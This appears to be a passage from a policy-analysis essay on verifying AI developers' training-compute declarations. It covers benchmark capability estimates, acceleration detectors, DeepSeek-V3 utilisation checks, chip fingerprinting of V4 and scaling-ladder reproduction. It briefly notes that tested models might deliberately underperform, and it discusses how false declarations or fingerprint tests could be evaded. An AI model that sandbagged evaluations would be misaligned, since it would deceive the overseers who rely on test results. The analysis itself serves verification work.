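Estimates are least precise for the strongest models, because few tests are hard enough. When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview on a similar scale in April 2026, using hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, it found that most were below the model's level. Easy tests give little information about how far above them a model is.

Developers may also have tuned their models to the tests. The Rosetta Stone paper checked for this by estimating each model's capability separately on two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later: those on which at least one large developer had published a score, and those on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units stronger on the first group, which would correspond to about twice the compute. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large, so this one could be chance. But it is an average across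 the industry, and a developer with a reason to inflate its scores could produce a much larger gap. A verifier would do better to use its own questions that no developer has seen.

### Which tests improve

A verifier can learn more from a model's scores on individual benchmarks than from a single capability number. Extra pre-training compute tends to improve a model on every kind of task, whereas targeted data improves it on the targeted tasks. The Rosetta Stone paper predicts each model's score on each benchmark from its overall capability, so a model's strengths and weaknesses appear as differences from the predicted scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse. The paper treats this as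 weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

The conditions of the test matter too. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI's possible explanation is that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. (With only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, the analysis could also have missed a real change.)

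A verifier could test the suspicious model on private questions across many subjects, with a fixed token allowance and no tools. If most of its surplus capability disappears, the cause was probably tuning to the tests, extra compute per answer or elaborate scaffolds, none of which is a breach. If the surplus persists in every subject, the remaining explanations are better algorithms, generally better data, distillation and hidden compute.

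A developer whose model is unusually strong in only some areas may still have used hidden compute. Reinforcement learning now takes a substantial amount of compute, and a developer could run it on undeclared chips. The resulting model would be unusually strong at mathematics and programming and ordinary elsewhere, but so would a model from an honest developer who was good at reinforcement learning.

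### How unusual a gain has to be

Even a well-measured gain is suspicious only if honest developers rarely achieve it. Anson Ho's estimate in the Epoch AI review was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Since 10 is five times 2 and 50 is five times 10, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, fits the interval naturally. In a bell curve, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so one standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 5 / 1.28 ≈ 1.26, which is a factor of 3.5.

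Suppose a model comes out a year after the baseline models and is 30 times as efficient. That is three times the central estimate, or ln 3 / 1.26 ≈ 0.87 standard deviations above it. Ordinary progress would have about a 19% chance of matching or exceeding it. For a model 100 times as efficient, the chance is about 3%. The sixfold gap in the example, measured against year-old models, is below the central estimate, and ordinary progress would have about a two-in-three chance of matching or exceeding it.

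These figures are too low for large gains, because Ho's interval describes doubt about the average rate and leaves out the differences between developers, which are large. GPT-5 used around a fifth of Grok 4's compute but scores 0.14 units higher in the Rosetta Stone paper. By the paper's formula, OpenAI's training was about 11 times as efficient as xAI's. Suppose a developer one standard deviation better than its peers is three times as efficient as the average. That number is a guess, and the known pairs were noticed because they were extreme, but it gives a rough sense of the size of the effect.

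| Efficiency gain after one year | Chance of an honest match, average rate only | Chance with differences between developers |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | 66% | 62% |
| 30× | 19% | 26% |
| 100× | 3% | 8% |

A verifier also notices the most surprising model, rather than one picked at random. Even if it knew that the average was exactly 10×, each honest developer in this illustration would have about a 2% chance of reaching 100×. Among 20 independent developers, the chance that at least one would reach it is about 30%. A verifier using a threshold that looks strict for a single model will therefore accuse an innocent developer every few years.

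Each of these percentages is the probability of such a gain if the developer is honest. To calculate the probability that the developer is honest given such a gain, we also need to know how common cheating is and how often it would produce a similar gain.

### Watching for a change of pace

A verifier could follow a series of models, rather than judging just one, and look for a sudden acceleration. The Rosetta Stone paper tested how well this works on artificial data. In its simulated histories, capabilities rose steadily and then sped up at a known date, while benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. The detector received only the models' scores, and each model had taken a random quarter of the tests. It estimated capabilities from these scores, fitted a line with one bend to the strongest models, and raised a flag if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded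 a set threshold.

With ordinary noise, the detector took two to three months to find a doubling of pace. Raising the noise from half to four times its usual level made detection take about four times as long. The detector was also faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Accelerations of 4× or 8× were hardly any easier to find than a doubling. Concealment by one developer or state resembles the harder cases, with few models and noisy scores.

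On histories with no acceleration, the detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The paper recommends using it alongside other evidence to flag cases for investigation.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a flag would mean. Assume that 5% of the parties under watch are hiding compute and that the detector catches 90% of those. Then

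P(hiding, given a flag) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.38) ≈ 0.11

If 50 of 1,000 parties are cheating, the detector flags 45 of them, but it also flags 361 of the 950 honest ones. Only 45 of the 406 flags are right, so a flag raises the probability that a party is cheating from 5% to about 11%. That probability would be 25% with the best false-alarm rate in the experiment, 14%, and 8% with the worst. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 5% for a flagged party to have an even chance of cheating.

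Even 11% is too high, because the false alarms in the experiment came only from noise, and honest developers sometimes do speed up. If a fifth of them did so during the period under watch, and the detector caught 90% of those too, the figure would fall to about 9%. The absence of an alarm is more useful, lowering suspicion from 5% to under 1% on the same assumptions, but only if the party lets the verifier test its best models and those models don't deliberately underperform.

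The one break that the paper found in real data shows both problems. On scores from 2023 onward, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, an acceleration of 1.95×. The paper's threshold was 2×, so its detector would have narrowly missed a real change. The cause was almost certainly developers starting to train reasoning models, not hidden compute. But the first of those models, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The estimate is probably early because reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster trend, and a line that can bend but not jump has to turn upwards early to fit one. Epoch AI separately estimated a 90% acceleration in its own index, also dated to April 2024, but only a 40% acceleration in METR's time-horizon data, dated to October. A verifier trying to match a break with the month in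 which chips went missing could easily be half a year off.

The choice of comparison also matters. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was a delayed effect of reasoning models, a verifier tracking each company separately would have seen a new break in Anthropic's trend, long after the innocent cause of the 2024 break was known.

Anthropic applied the paper's method to itself in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, to find out whether AI assistance was speeding up its research. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.86× to 4.3×, depending on which of three earlier models it chose as the point where the trend bends, and that choice determined whether the result passed a 2× threshold. Anthropic knew exactly how much compute it had used and what its researchers had changed, but it still wrote that the slope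 "does not, on its own, tell us why".

Anthropic attributed the gains to human research after interviewing the people who had made the advances. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest for it to support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. Outside reviewers received more of the details. METR later studied the company and reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it.

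## What published architecture and training details can show

Some developers publish a model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, and the chips used to train it. A verifier can check these figures against one another without the developer's cooperation. The most disputed case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 together with its weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can download). It matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about ten times as much compute to train, on most tests, and many people concluded that DeepSeek was hiding compute. The declared training run comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ declared in the running example.

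### Checking the declared run

According to DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it read 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training. The Commission's parameter formula, which researchers usually write as 6ND (N for parameters, D for tokens), gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

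N has to be the 37 billion active parameters, because only the parameters used to process a token add to its compute. A verifier who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had exceeded a 10²⁵ cap sixfold, when it had used a third of that cap.

The second route uses the hardware details. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia built to comply with American export rules. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links between chips. DeepSeek reports using 2.788 million chip-hours, of which 2.664 million went to pre-training, 119,000 to extending the model to longer documents, and 5,000 to post-training. That is about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that total gives about 330 trillion operations per chip per second, a third of the H800's peak of 989 trillion.

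Five months later, DeepSeek's engineers published measurements from the cluster. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 385 trillion operations per chip per second, or 39% of peak, and 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the declared pre-training figure to within a fraction of a percent. The paper also counts about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from 6ND. The extra 13% is presumably attention, the step in which each token draws on the earlier ones. 6ND leaves out this computation, which grows with the length of the passage.

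Epoch AI (2025) did the sum independently and got 23%. It used the 8-bit peak, which is higher because chips multiply faster when each number takes up fewer bits, and it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. The same run therefore has several utilisation figures:

| Calculation | FLOP | Peak per chip (trillion a second) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND over all declared hours | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 989 (16-bit) | 33% |
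| Zhao and colleagues, measured | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 989 (16-bit) | 39% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,500 (8-bit, slower H800) | 23% |
| Epoch AI's method with the chip DeepSeek used | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1,980 (8-bit) | 17% |

A verifier comparing utilisation across developers has to fix the peak first, or it will find twofold discrepancies that come from the denominator.

Running at a third of peak is ordinary for a model like V3. It spreads its parameters over many chips and sends each token to a few of them, so the chips spend much of their time exchanging data. Epoch AI estimated that if all the traffic went over the slower network between machines, sending tokens to the right chips in the forward pass would alone take over 11 days. With the return traffic and the backward pass, communication could take longer than the entire 55-day run. DeepSeek got around this by scheduling communication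 and arithmetic at the same time and by limiting each token to four machines. Even so, it set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores for moving data, and Zhao and colleagues measured about a tenth of each 20-second training step as idle time. Epoch AI thought the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

If DeepSeek had declared half a million chip-hours, each chip would have needed to sustain 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, over 90% of the 8-bit peak. Nobody trains a large model at that rate, so the declared figure would almost certainly have been too low. If it had declared 25 million, utilisation would have been under 4%, which would mean that either the training was very inefficient or the chips did a lot of work that the token count leaves out.

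Low utilisation can also have an innocent explanation, as in V3's document-length stage. The report gives 2,000 training steps at about 63 million tokens each, or 126 billion tokens in all. By 6ND that is 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, which implies only 7% utilisation over 119,000 chip-hours. But the passages in this stage were 8 to 32 times longer than in pre-training, so attention took far more compute per token than 6ND allows for, and a verifier who applied the formula mechanically would have flagged the stage.

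If the reported chip-hours are true, this check can rule out large amounts of hidden compute. Doing six times the declared computation in the same hours would have required 104% of the chips' peak 8-bit throughput, which is impossible, and even twice the declared computation would have been hard to achieve in practice. So if DeepSeek had used six times the declared computation to train V3, as in the running example, it would have had to lie about the hours.

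### Where the savings came from

A developer's claim to have used little compute is easier to believe when the developer also explains how. DeepSeek published several efficiency techniques, which differ in what they save.

Mixture-of-experts lowers the FLOP count the most. In most layers, V3 has 256 small networks called experts, plus one that every token uses, and a router picks 8 of the 256 for each token. This lets the model store a great deal while using only a small part of it for each token. Zhao and colleagues put the computation at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

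DeepSeek's compressed attention mainly saves memory when the model runs. As a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token to use in processing later ones. V3 compresses that record to 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. This does little to reduce training FLOP directly, and according to Epoch AI it increases the arithmetic needed to generate long answers. It may help indirectly, because in DeepSeek's experiments on the earlier V2 model it gave better results than the usual ways of shrinking the record. Epoch AI wasn't sure how far to trust those experiments.

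The third measure, 8-bit training, stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which doubles a chip's theoretical speed, so the same operations take fewer chip-hours. The difficulty is rounding error. In one test, DeepSeek found that the H800's built-in 8-bit arithmetic could be off by nearly 2%. It compensated by scaling numbers in small blocks and moving the running totals into 32-bit format after every 128 multiplications. For a verifier, 8-bit training can explain a surprisingly low count of chip-hours, but not a low count of FLOP.

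The standard way to measure a component's contribution is an ablation, which means training the model with and without it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains no ablations of the two architectural measures and refers back to V2. DeepSeek did test 8-bit training, using models of about 16 billion and 230 billion total parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens in 8-bit and in 16-bit. The loss differed by less than 0.25% between the two precisions.

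DeepSeek also ran ablations on two smaller ideas. The first trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one. In the larger test model, this raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 44.5 to 53.7, but lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 67.5 to 66.6. The loss barely changed, from 0.658 to 0.657. The second is a new way of spreading work evenly across the experts, which raised the HumanEval score from 40.2 to 46.3 and cut the loss from 0.656 to 0.652.

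These results are hard to use as evidence because they show the components' benefits as score differences, while a verifier needs to know how many times more compute a plain model would have required. That multiple also depends on the measure used. Predicting two tokens saves almost no compute when measured by loss, as in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, but would appear to save a lot on a programming benchmark. DeepSeek also ran none of these tests at V3's full size. Zhao and colleagues explain that full-scale ablations cost too much, so the company tries each idea on small models, tunes a little at larger scale, and then combines everything in a single run. That is sensible engineering, but it leaves the contribution of each part at full scale unknown, possibly even to DeepSeek. The report also contains no ablation of the training data, although DeepSeek says it raised the share of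 mathematics and code.

### Was Llama 3.1 405B a fair baseline?

Most of the surprise at DeepSeek-V3 came from comparing it with Meta's largest model, which used about 11 times as many chip-hours. Meta's model also uses about ten times as many operations per token and was trained on a similar number of tokens, so its larger FLOP count explains nearly all of the difference. Meta's chips and DeepSeek's did about the same amount of arithmetic per hour.

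DeepSeek ran the base models (before post-training) through its own tests. The results look different depending on the column:

| Base model | FLOP per token (billion) | Loss on mixed text (lower is better) | MMLU-Pro | MATH | RACE-High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 250 | 0.548 | 64.4 | 61.6 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,448 | 0.542 | 52.8 | 49.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 394 | 0.638 | 58.3 | 54.4 | 50.3 |
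| DeepSeek-V2 | 155 | 0.606 | 51.4 | 43.4 | 52.6 |

V3 is far ahead of Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, but clearly behind on RACE-High, a reading comprehension exam. This pattern fits extra mathematics and code in the training data better than it fits extra compute.

Llama 3.1 405B is a poor baseline for V3 because it used more compute than its scores on MMLU-Pro and MATH required. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B beat it on both tests with less than a quarter of the compute, 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate behind Scher's catch-up figures. V3's compute reduction is about tenfold relative to Llama but 2.6-fold relative to Qwen. Because V3 is a better model than Qwen, the reduction at equal strength is somewhat larger than 2.6-fold. Epoch AI preferred to compare V3 with Llama 3 70B, which used about twice V3's compute and did much worse. It attributed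 the difference to architecture that Meta had not used and perhaps to better data.

Llama 3.1 405B was a reasonable yardstick for V3 on plain text prediction, where targeted data helps least. V3 nearly equals it there with a tenth of the operations. The blog post that added up algorithmic gains since 2018 credited mixture-of-experts with a gain of only 2× to 3×. If that's right, the remaining factor of three to five comes from data, other improvements and any inefficiency on Meta's part. A verifier in early 2025 would have had no published measurement of how much each contributed.

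The size of V3's unexplained gain depends partly on which model it is compared with. Scher's catch-up rates are based on the model that used the least training compute at each capability level. A verifier who instead compares a new model with the one that used the most will almost always find a large unexplained gain.

### What the sceptics were disputing

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours cost $5.6 million. That figure was reported around the world in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. People who knew what American companies spent on AI found the figure absurd. Epoch AI examined the charge that DeepSeek had misreported the cost and found it implausible, with "no evidence they are underreporting costs".

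The most detailed sceptical account is *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation: about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and a large number of H20s, a weaker chip made for China. It put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, and on operating them at another $944 million. These sums make DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million look dishonest.

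But they are totals for different things, so DeepSeek could own 50,000 chips and still have trained V3 on 2,048, about 4% of the estimated fleet. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and Patel and colleagues say the two use them at several sites for trading, serving models to customers, research and training. Over a year, 50,000 chips supply 438 million chip-hours, and V3's declared run would have used 0.6% of that.

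It is compatible with cheating too. A run six times as large would have needed about 12,300 chips for the same two months, and by this estimate the company had them. A chip count of this kind tells a verifier what a developer could have done, so it's most useful when it is small. If DeepSeek had owned only 3,000 chips, nobody would have needed to argue about a secret sixfold run. (The estimate itself rests on SemiAnalysis's own tracking of the chip market, which outsiders can't check in detail.)

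Patel and colleagues' main complaint about the $5.6 million figure was that it covers only part of the cost. They compare it to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. DeepSeek had said much the same directly after the cost table in its report, where it noted that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure became misleading when other people repeated it without that caveat.

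### The final run and the research behind it

The final run produces the released weights. Total research compute also includes the experiments that taught the developer how to do that run, the failed attempts, and the earlier models. The gap can be very large, and DeepSeek published enough to put a lower bound on it. Its ablations of the two smaller ideas and of 8-bit training amount to about a dozen runs, if no run was used in more than one ablation. Estimating each run's compute as 6ND gives a total of roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth of the final run. This counts only the experiments reported in the paper. Compressed attention alone took several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues.

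How a verifier should treat these experiments depends on the agreement. The Commission's guidelines would let DeepSeek leave them out. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, each of the dozen runs is large enough to need advance approval. DeepSeek's published numbers could therefore be fully honest under the guidelines even if the runs broke the treaty a dozen times.

Earlier models also supplied training data for V3. DeepSeek used an internal R1-type model to write many of the reasoning examples for V3's post-training, and V2.5 to write the rest of the answers. The Commission would let DeepSeek omit the compute used to train those parent models, but would expect it to count the compute used to generate private examples. The cost table lists 5,000 chip-hours for post-training without a breakdown.

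DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave no compute figure when it came out, so Epoch AI estimated one from the details it did contain. About 8,000 training steps, with an assumed 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, come to 2.1 trillion tokens. At 8 operations per active parameter per token (the usual 6, plus 2 for the costlier attention), that is 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million of chip time. The number of questions per step was a guess based on an earlier DeepSeek paper, and halving it would halve the estimate.

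Patel and colleagues thought instead that DeepSeek had left the figure out because it would have revealed more chips than the company wanted to admit. In September 2025 DeepSeek published its own figure of $294,000, on 512 H800s, in the journal *Nature*. At $2 an hour that is about 147,000 chip-hours, a twentieth of V3's run. If DeepSeek's number is right, Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high, and the 20% share that Erben and colleagues gave to R1's post-training looks too high as well. I would not make much of a threefold error when one input was a guess, but errors like this are to be expected when outsiders estimate the compute used for reinforcement learning, which takes a growing share of developers' compute.

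### The argument from trend

Dario Amodei responded to the excitement in January 2025 by arguing that V3 followed the existing trend in costs. If the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and V3 was still behind the best American models by about a factor of two in compute, then V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as year-old American models. The figures roughly fit, since Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, and eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million.

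The main weakness of Amodei's argument is that published estimates of the yearly saving range from 2× to 200×, so a wide range of results would count as on trend. He also runs a competitor and had a reason to make V3 look ordinary. At 2× a year, V3 would have been about twice as cheap as expected. At 10×, it would have cost about two and a half times as much as expected. The trend makes it unnecessary to assume hidden chips, but it would have made a false declaration of the same size look just as normal.

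### What DeepSeek stopped publishing

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and read 33 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 3% below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. That may well be a coincidence, but it shows that the rule for counting compute can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. In post-training, DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then a single model that learned from all of them. Adding only the compute that Epoch AI estimates for R1's reinforcement learning would put V4-Pro over the threshold. DeepSeek also mentions rolling training back after sudden jumps in the loss, and the token count may not include the repeated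 training.

The utilisation check can't be done for V4 because the chip figures are missing. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), points out that the V3 paper named its training chips and the V4 paper doesn't. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured, V3's cluster would have taken about 142 days to train V4-Pro. That is feasible, so the FLOP count alone doesn't prove that DeepSeek had newer hardware.

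In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), published two months before DeepSeek released V4, a senior American official claimed that the company had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100 and which the United States bars from export to China. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* instead reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Chinese Ascend chips. But in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026, months after V4 came out, which is hard to reconcile with that report. DeepSeek's own paper mentions Ascend chips in connection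 with running models, which people may have confused with training them.

Training starts from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them depends on its hardware. Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026) recovered traces of those starting values from published weights and searched for the chip layout that would reproduce them. DeepSeek's V3 matched the H100's generation, as the company had declared, though the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell. The method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and the matches were far too strong to be chance. DePue also reproduced the result for the smaller V4 model on physical Blackwell chips.

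This is strong evidence about which chips created the starting values. As DePue acknowledges, the claim that the same chips did the training is an inference, though a natural one. A developer that knew about the test could presumably generate its starting values on a permitted chip and train on a forbidden one.

The fingerprint also doesn't show how much compute was used. DePue estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method starts from 6ND and DeepSeek's own token counts. If DeepSeek had understated the tokens, the estimate would be too low by the same factor.

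For a verifier of a compute cap, unlisted chips are a more serious problem than banned ones. Using a banned chip breaks an export rule but needn't add undeclared operations to a training run. But if a developer has thousands of chips that no official account lists, the verifier can't rely on any upper limit on its training compute inferred from known chips.

### How a false declaration could pass

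The parameter count is the only number in the V3 calculation that outsiders can confirm, because anyone can download the weights and count them. Epoch AI calculated 58 layers × 256 experts × 3 matrices × 2,048 × 7,168 = 654 billion parameters, which is nearly all of the declared 671 billion. The token and chip-hour figures come only from DeepSeek.

The details that Zhao and colleagues added are consistent with one another. A training step covers 15,360 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens. At 19.9 seconds a step, the cluster processes about 273 billion tokens a day, which matches the 272.8 billion they report. Inventing figures that agree like this would take care. But these figures are all rates, so readers can't tell from them how long the run lasted or how many such clusters were working.

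If DeepSeek had actually trained V3 on 89 trillion tokens with 16.7 million chip-hours, and divided both figures by six before publishing, every check in this section would give the same result. Utilisation would still be a third, and the speed per chip and the cost per token would be unchanged.

Other facts make that particular lie unlikely. On 2,048 chips the real run would have lasted almost eleven months, but DeepSeek had released V2 only seven months before V3. Finishing in under two months would have taken some 12,300 chips, more than half of the H800s and H100s that Patel and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek. The run would also have needed 89 trillion tokens of text. Sixteen months later, after a deliberate effort to build a larger collection, DeepSeek had a little over 32 trillion for V4, so in 2024 it would have had to train on the same text several times. Together with the modest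 gap between V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, this makes Epoch AI's verdict on V3 the reasonable one.

A lie that halved the reported compute would be much harder to rule out. The real run would take 4,096 chips for 54 days and about 30 trillion tokens, which is within reach of the company that Patel and colleagues describe. The published details would look the same, and doubling the compute adds only about 0.12 units of capability on the Rosetta Stone scale, too little for test scores to reveal the lie. A verifier would need the training records to catch it.

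## Independent reproduction from open recipes

A developer that credits a better method for its gain can publish the method so that other researchers can test it. How much they can test depends on what the developer releases. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model for under $5,090, distinguishes open-weight models from open-recipe ones. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3, but outsiders can't reconstruct its training without the training text, the order of that text and the full state of the run. An open recipe adds the data (or instructions for rebuilding it), the code and the detailed settings.

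### Four levels of test

Researchers can test a claimed gain at four levels, from running the finished model to retraining it from scratch. The costs below are rough figures for the running example, a declared run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Test | Compute needed | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-score the released weights | Almost none | The model is as strong as the developer claims |
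| Train small models with and without one component (ablation) | Almost none | The component helps at that size |
| Train a series of models at rising compute and extrapolate | 1–10% of the run | The size and direction of the recipe's gain, up to the largest model in the series |
| Repeat the full run | 100% of the run | The recipe can produce such a model with the declared compute |

Re-scoring catches a developer that exaggerated its results. It doesn't help in the running example, where the verifier's own tests have already shown that the model is strong.

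Repeating the full run would take a thousand H100s about ten weeks. It would also break the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and create a second copy of a model that the agreement may have been meant to prevent. Training a series of smaller models, which developers call a scaling ladder, provides much of the same information with far less compute.

The AI company Reflection describes its ladder in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It trains a baseline recipe at several sizes, with the same number of training tokens per active parameter each time, and fits a curve to the results:

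L = a × Cᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute, L is the loss, c is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises. If a new recipe reaches loss L with compute C, its gain over the baseline is

gain = (1 / C) × ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)

The term after 1 / C is the compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. Reflection treats changes of less than 5% as noise and gets little useful signal from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters.

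Suppose a developer attributes the sixfold gain in the example to a published method. A verifier trains the method at 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP and finds gains of 2.0×, 2.4×, 2.9× and 3.5×, which grow about 1.2 times at each step. The declared run is a step and a half above the largest of these, so extrapolating the trend gives a gain of about 4.6×. That leaves a factor of 1.3 unexplained, which could easily come from how the developer counted its compute. The four runs use 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total, under 4% of the declared run, and training the baseline at the same scales takes as much again.

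All this depends on how well small runs predict large ones, and the best public evidence comes from Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its code, data and training logs as it works. *About Delphi* describes a suite of Marin models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Before training the largest, the team used 300 times less compute than the run itself to forecast its loss, and the published forecast came within 0.2% of the actual value. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the forecast for a later model with 129 billion parameters came within 1%.

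A 1% error in the forecast loss matters because large changes in compute produce small changes in loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the compute needed to reach loss L is proportional to 1 / (L − 1.69)^6.5. At 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP the loss is about 1.88. Six times as much compute would lower it by only 2.4%, and twice as much would lower it by 1%. With a 1% forecast error, a verifier could therefore detect a sixfold understatement of compute but not a twofold one. With a forecast as good as Delphi's, the verifier could detect even a twofold understatement, which isn't possible from published architecture and training details. Either check requires the released weights, to measure their loss, and the complete recipe, including the data, to build the ladder, but DeepSeek released only the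 weights.

### Gains that change with scale

A component's benefit at small scale may be a poor guide to its benefit in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues investigated the source of the 22,000-fold compute saving that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They changed a small Transformer's standard components one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, reduced it by 7.9× compared with an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward.

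Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×. A verifier who multiplies the gains from a developer's ablations could therefore credit the algorithmic changes with almost three times their actual combined gain.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's compute advantage was 7.9× at a loss it reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29× at a lower loss that takes it roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The advantage grows because the Transformer's loss above its floor falls as compute to the power −0.093, while the LSTM's falls as compute to the power −0.067. Setting the two losses equal shows that the advantage scales as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, which is roughly a 2.4× increase for every tenfold increase in compute. At the compute that developers used in 2017, the advantage comes to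 about 77×.

The other large scale-dependent change is Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute it saves at each scale. At 10²⁰ FLOP the formula gives a saving of about 1.2×, which a small ablation could easily miss. At 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP it gives about 28×. If a developer had found the correction early, small tests of its method would have wrongly suggested that it was hiding compute. (The formula assumes that everyone else really followed the standard advice from before 2022, and the paper notes that this is unclear for many models.)

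At typical 2023 compute, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the extrapolated total gain is 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. These two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. By the 6ND rule, the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the paper extends the curves by a factor of more than 60,000, and the run in the example is over 200 times larger still. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. This evidence is enough to show that some gains grow with scale, but not how much a particular gain is worth at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

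The paper treats mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this is too low and cites two studies in which the gain also grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. If either estimate is right, mixture-of-experts explains most of how DeepSeek-V3 reached nearly the same loss as Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute.

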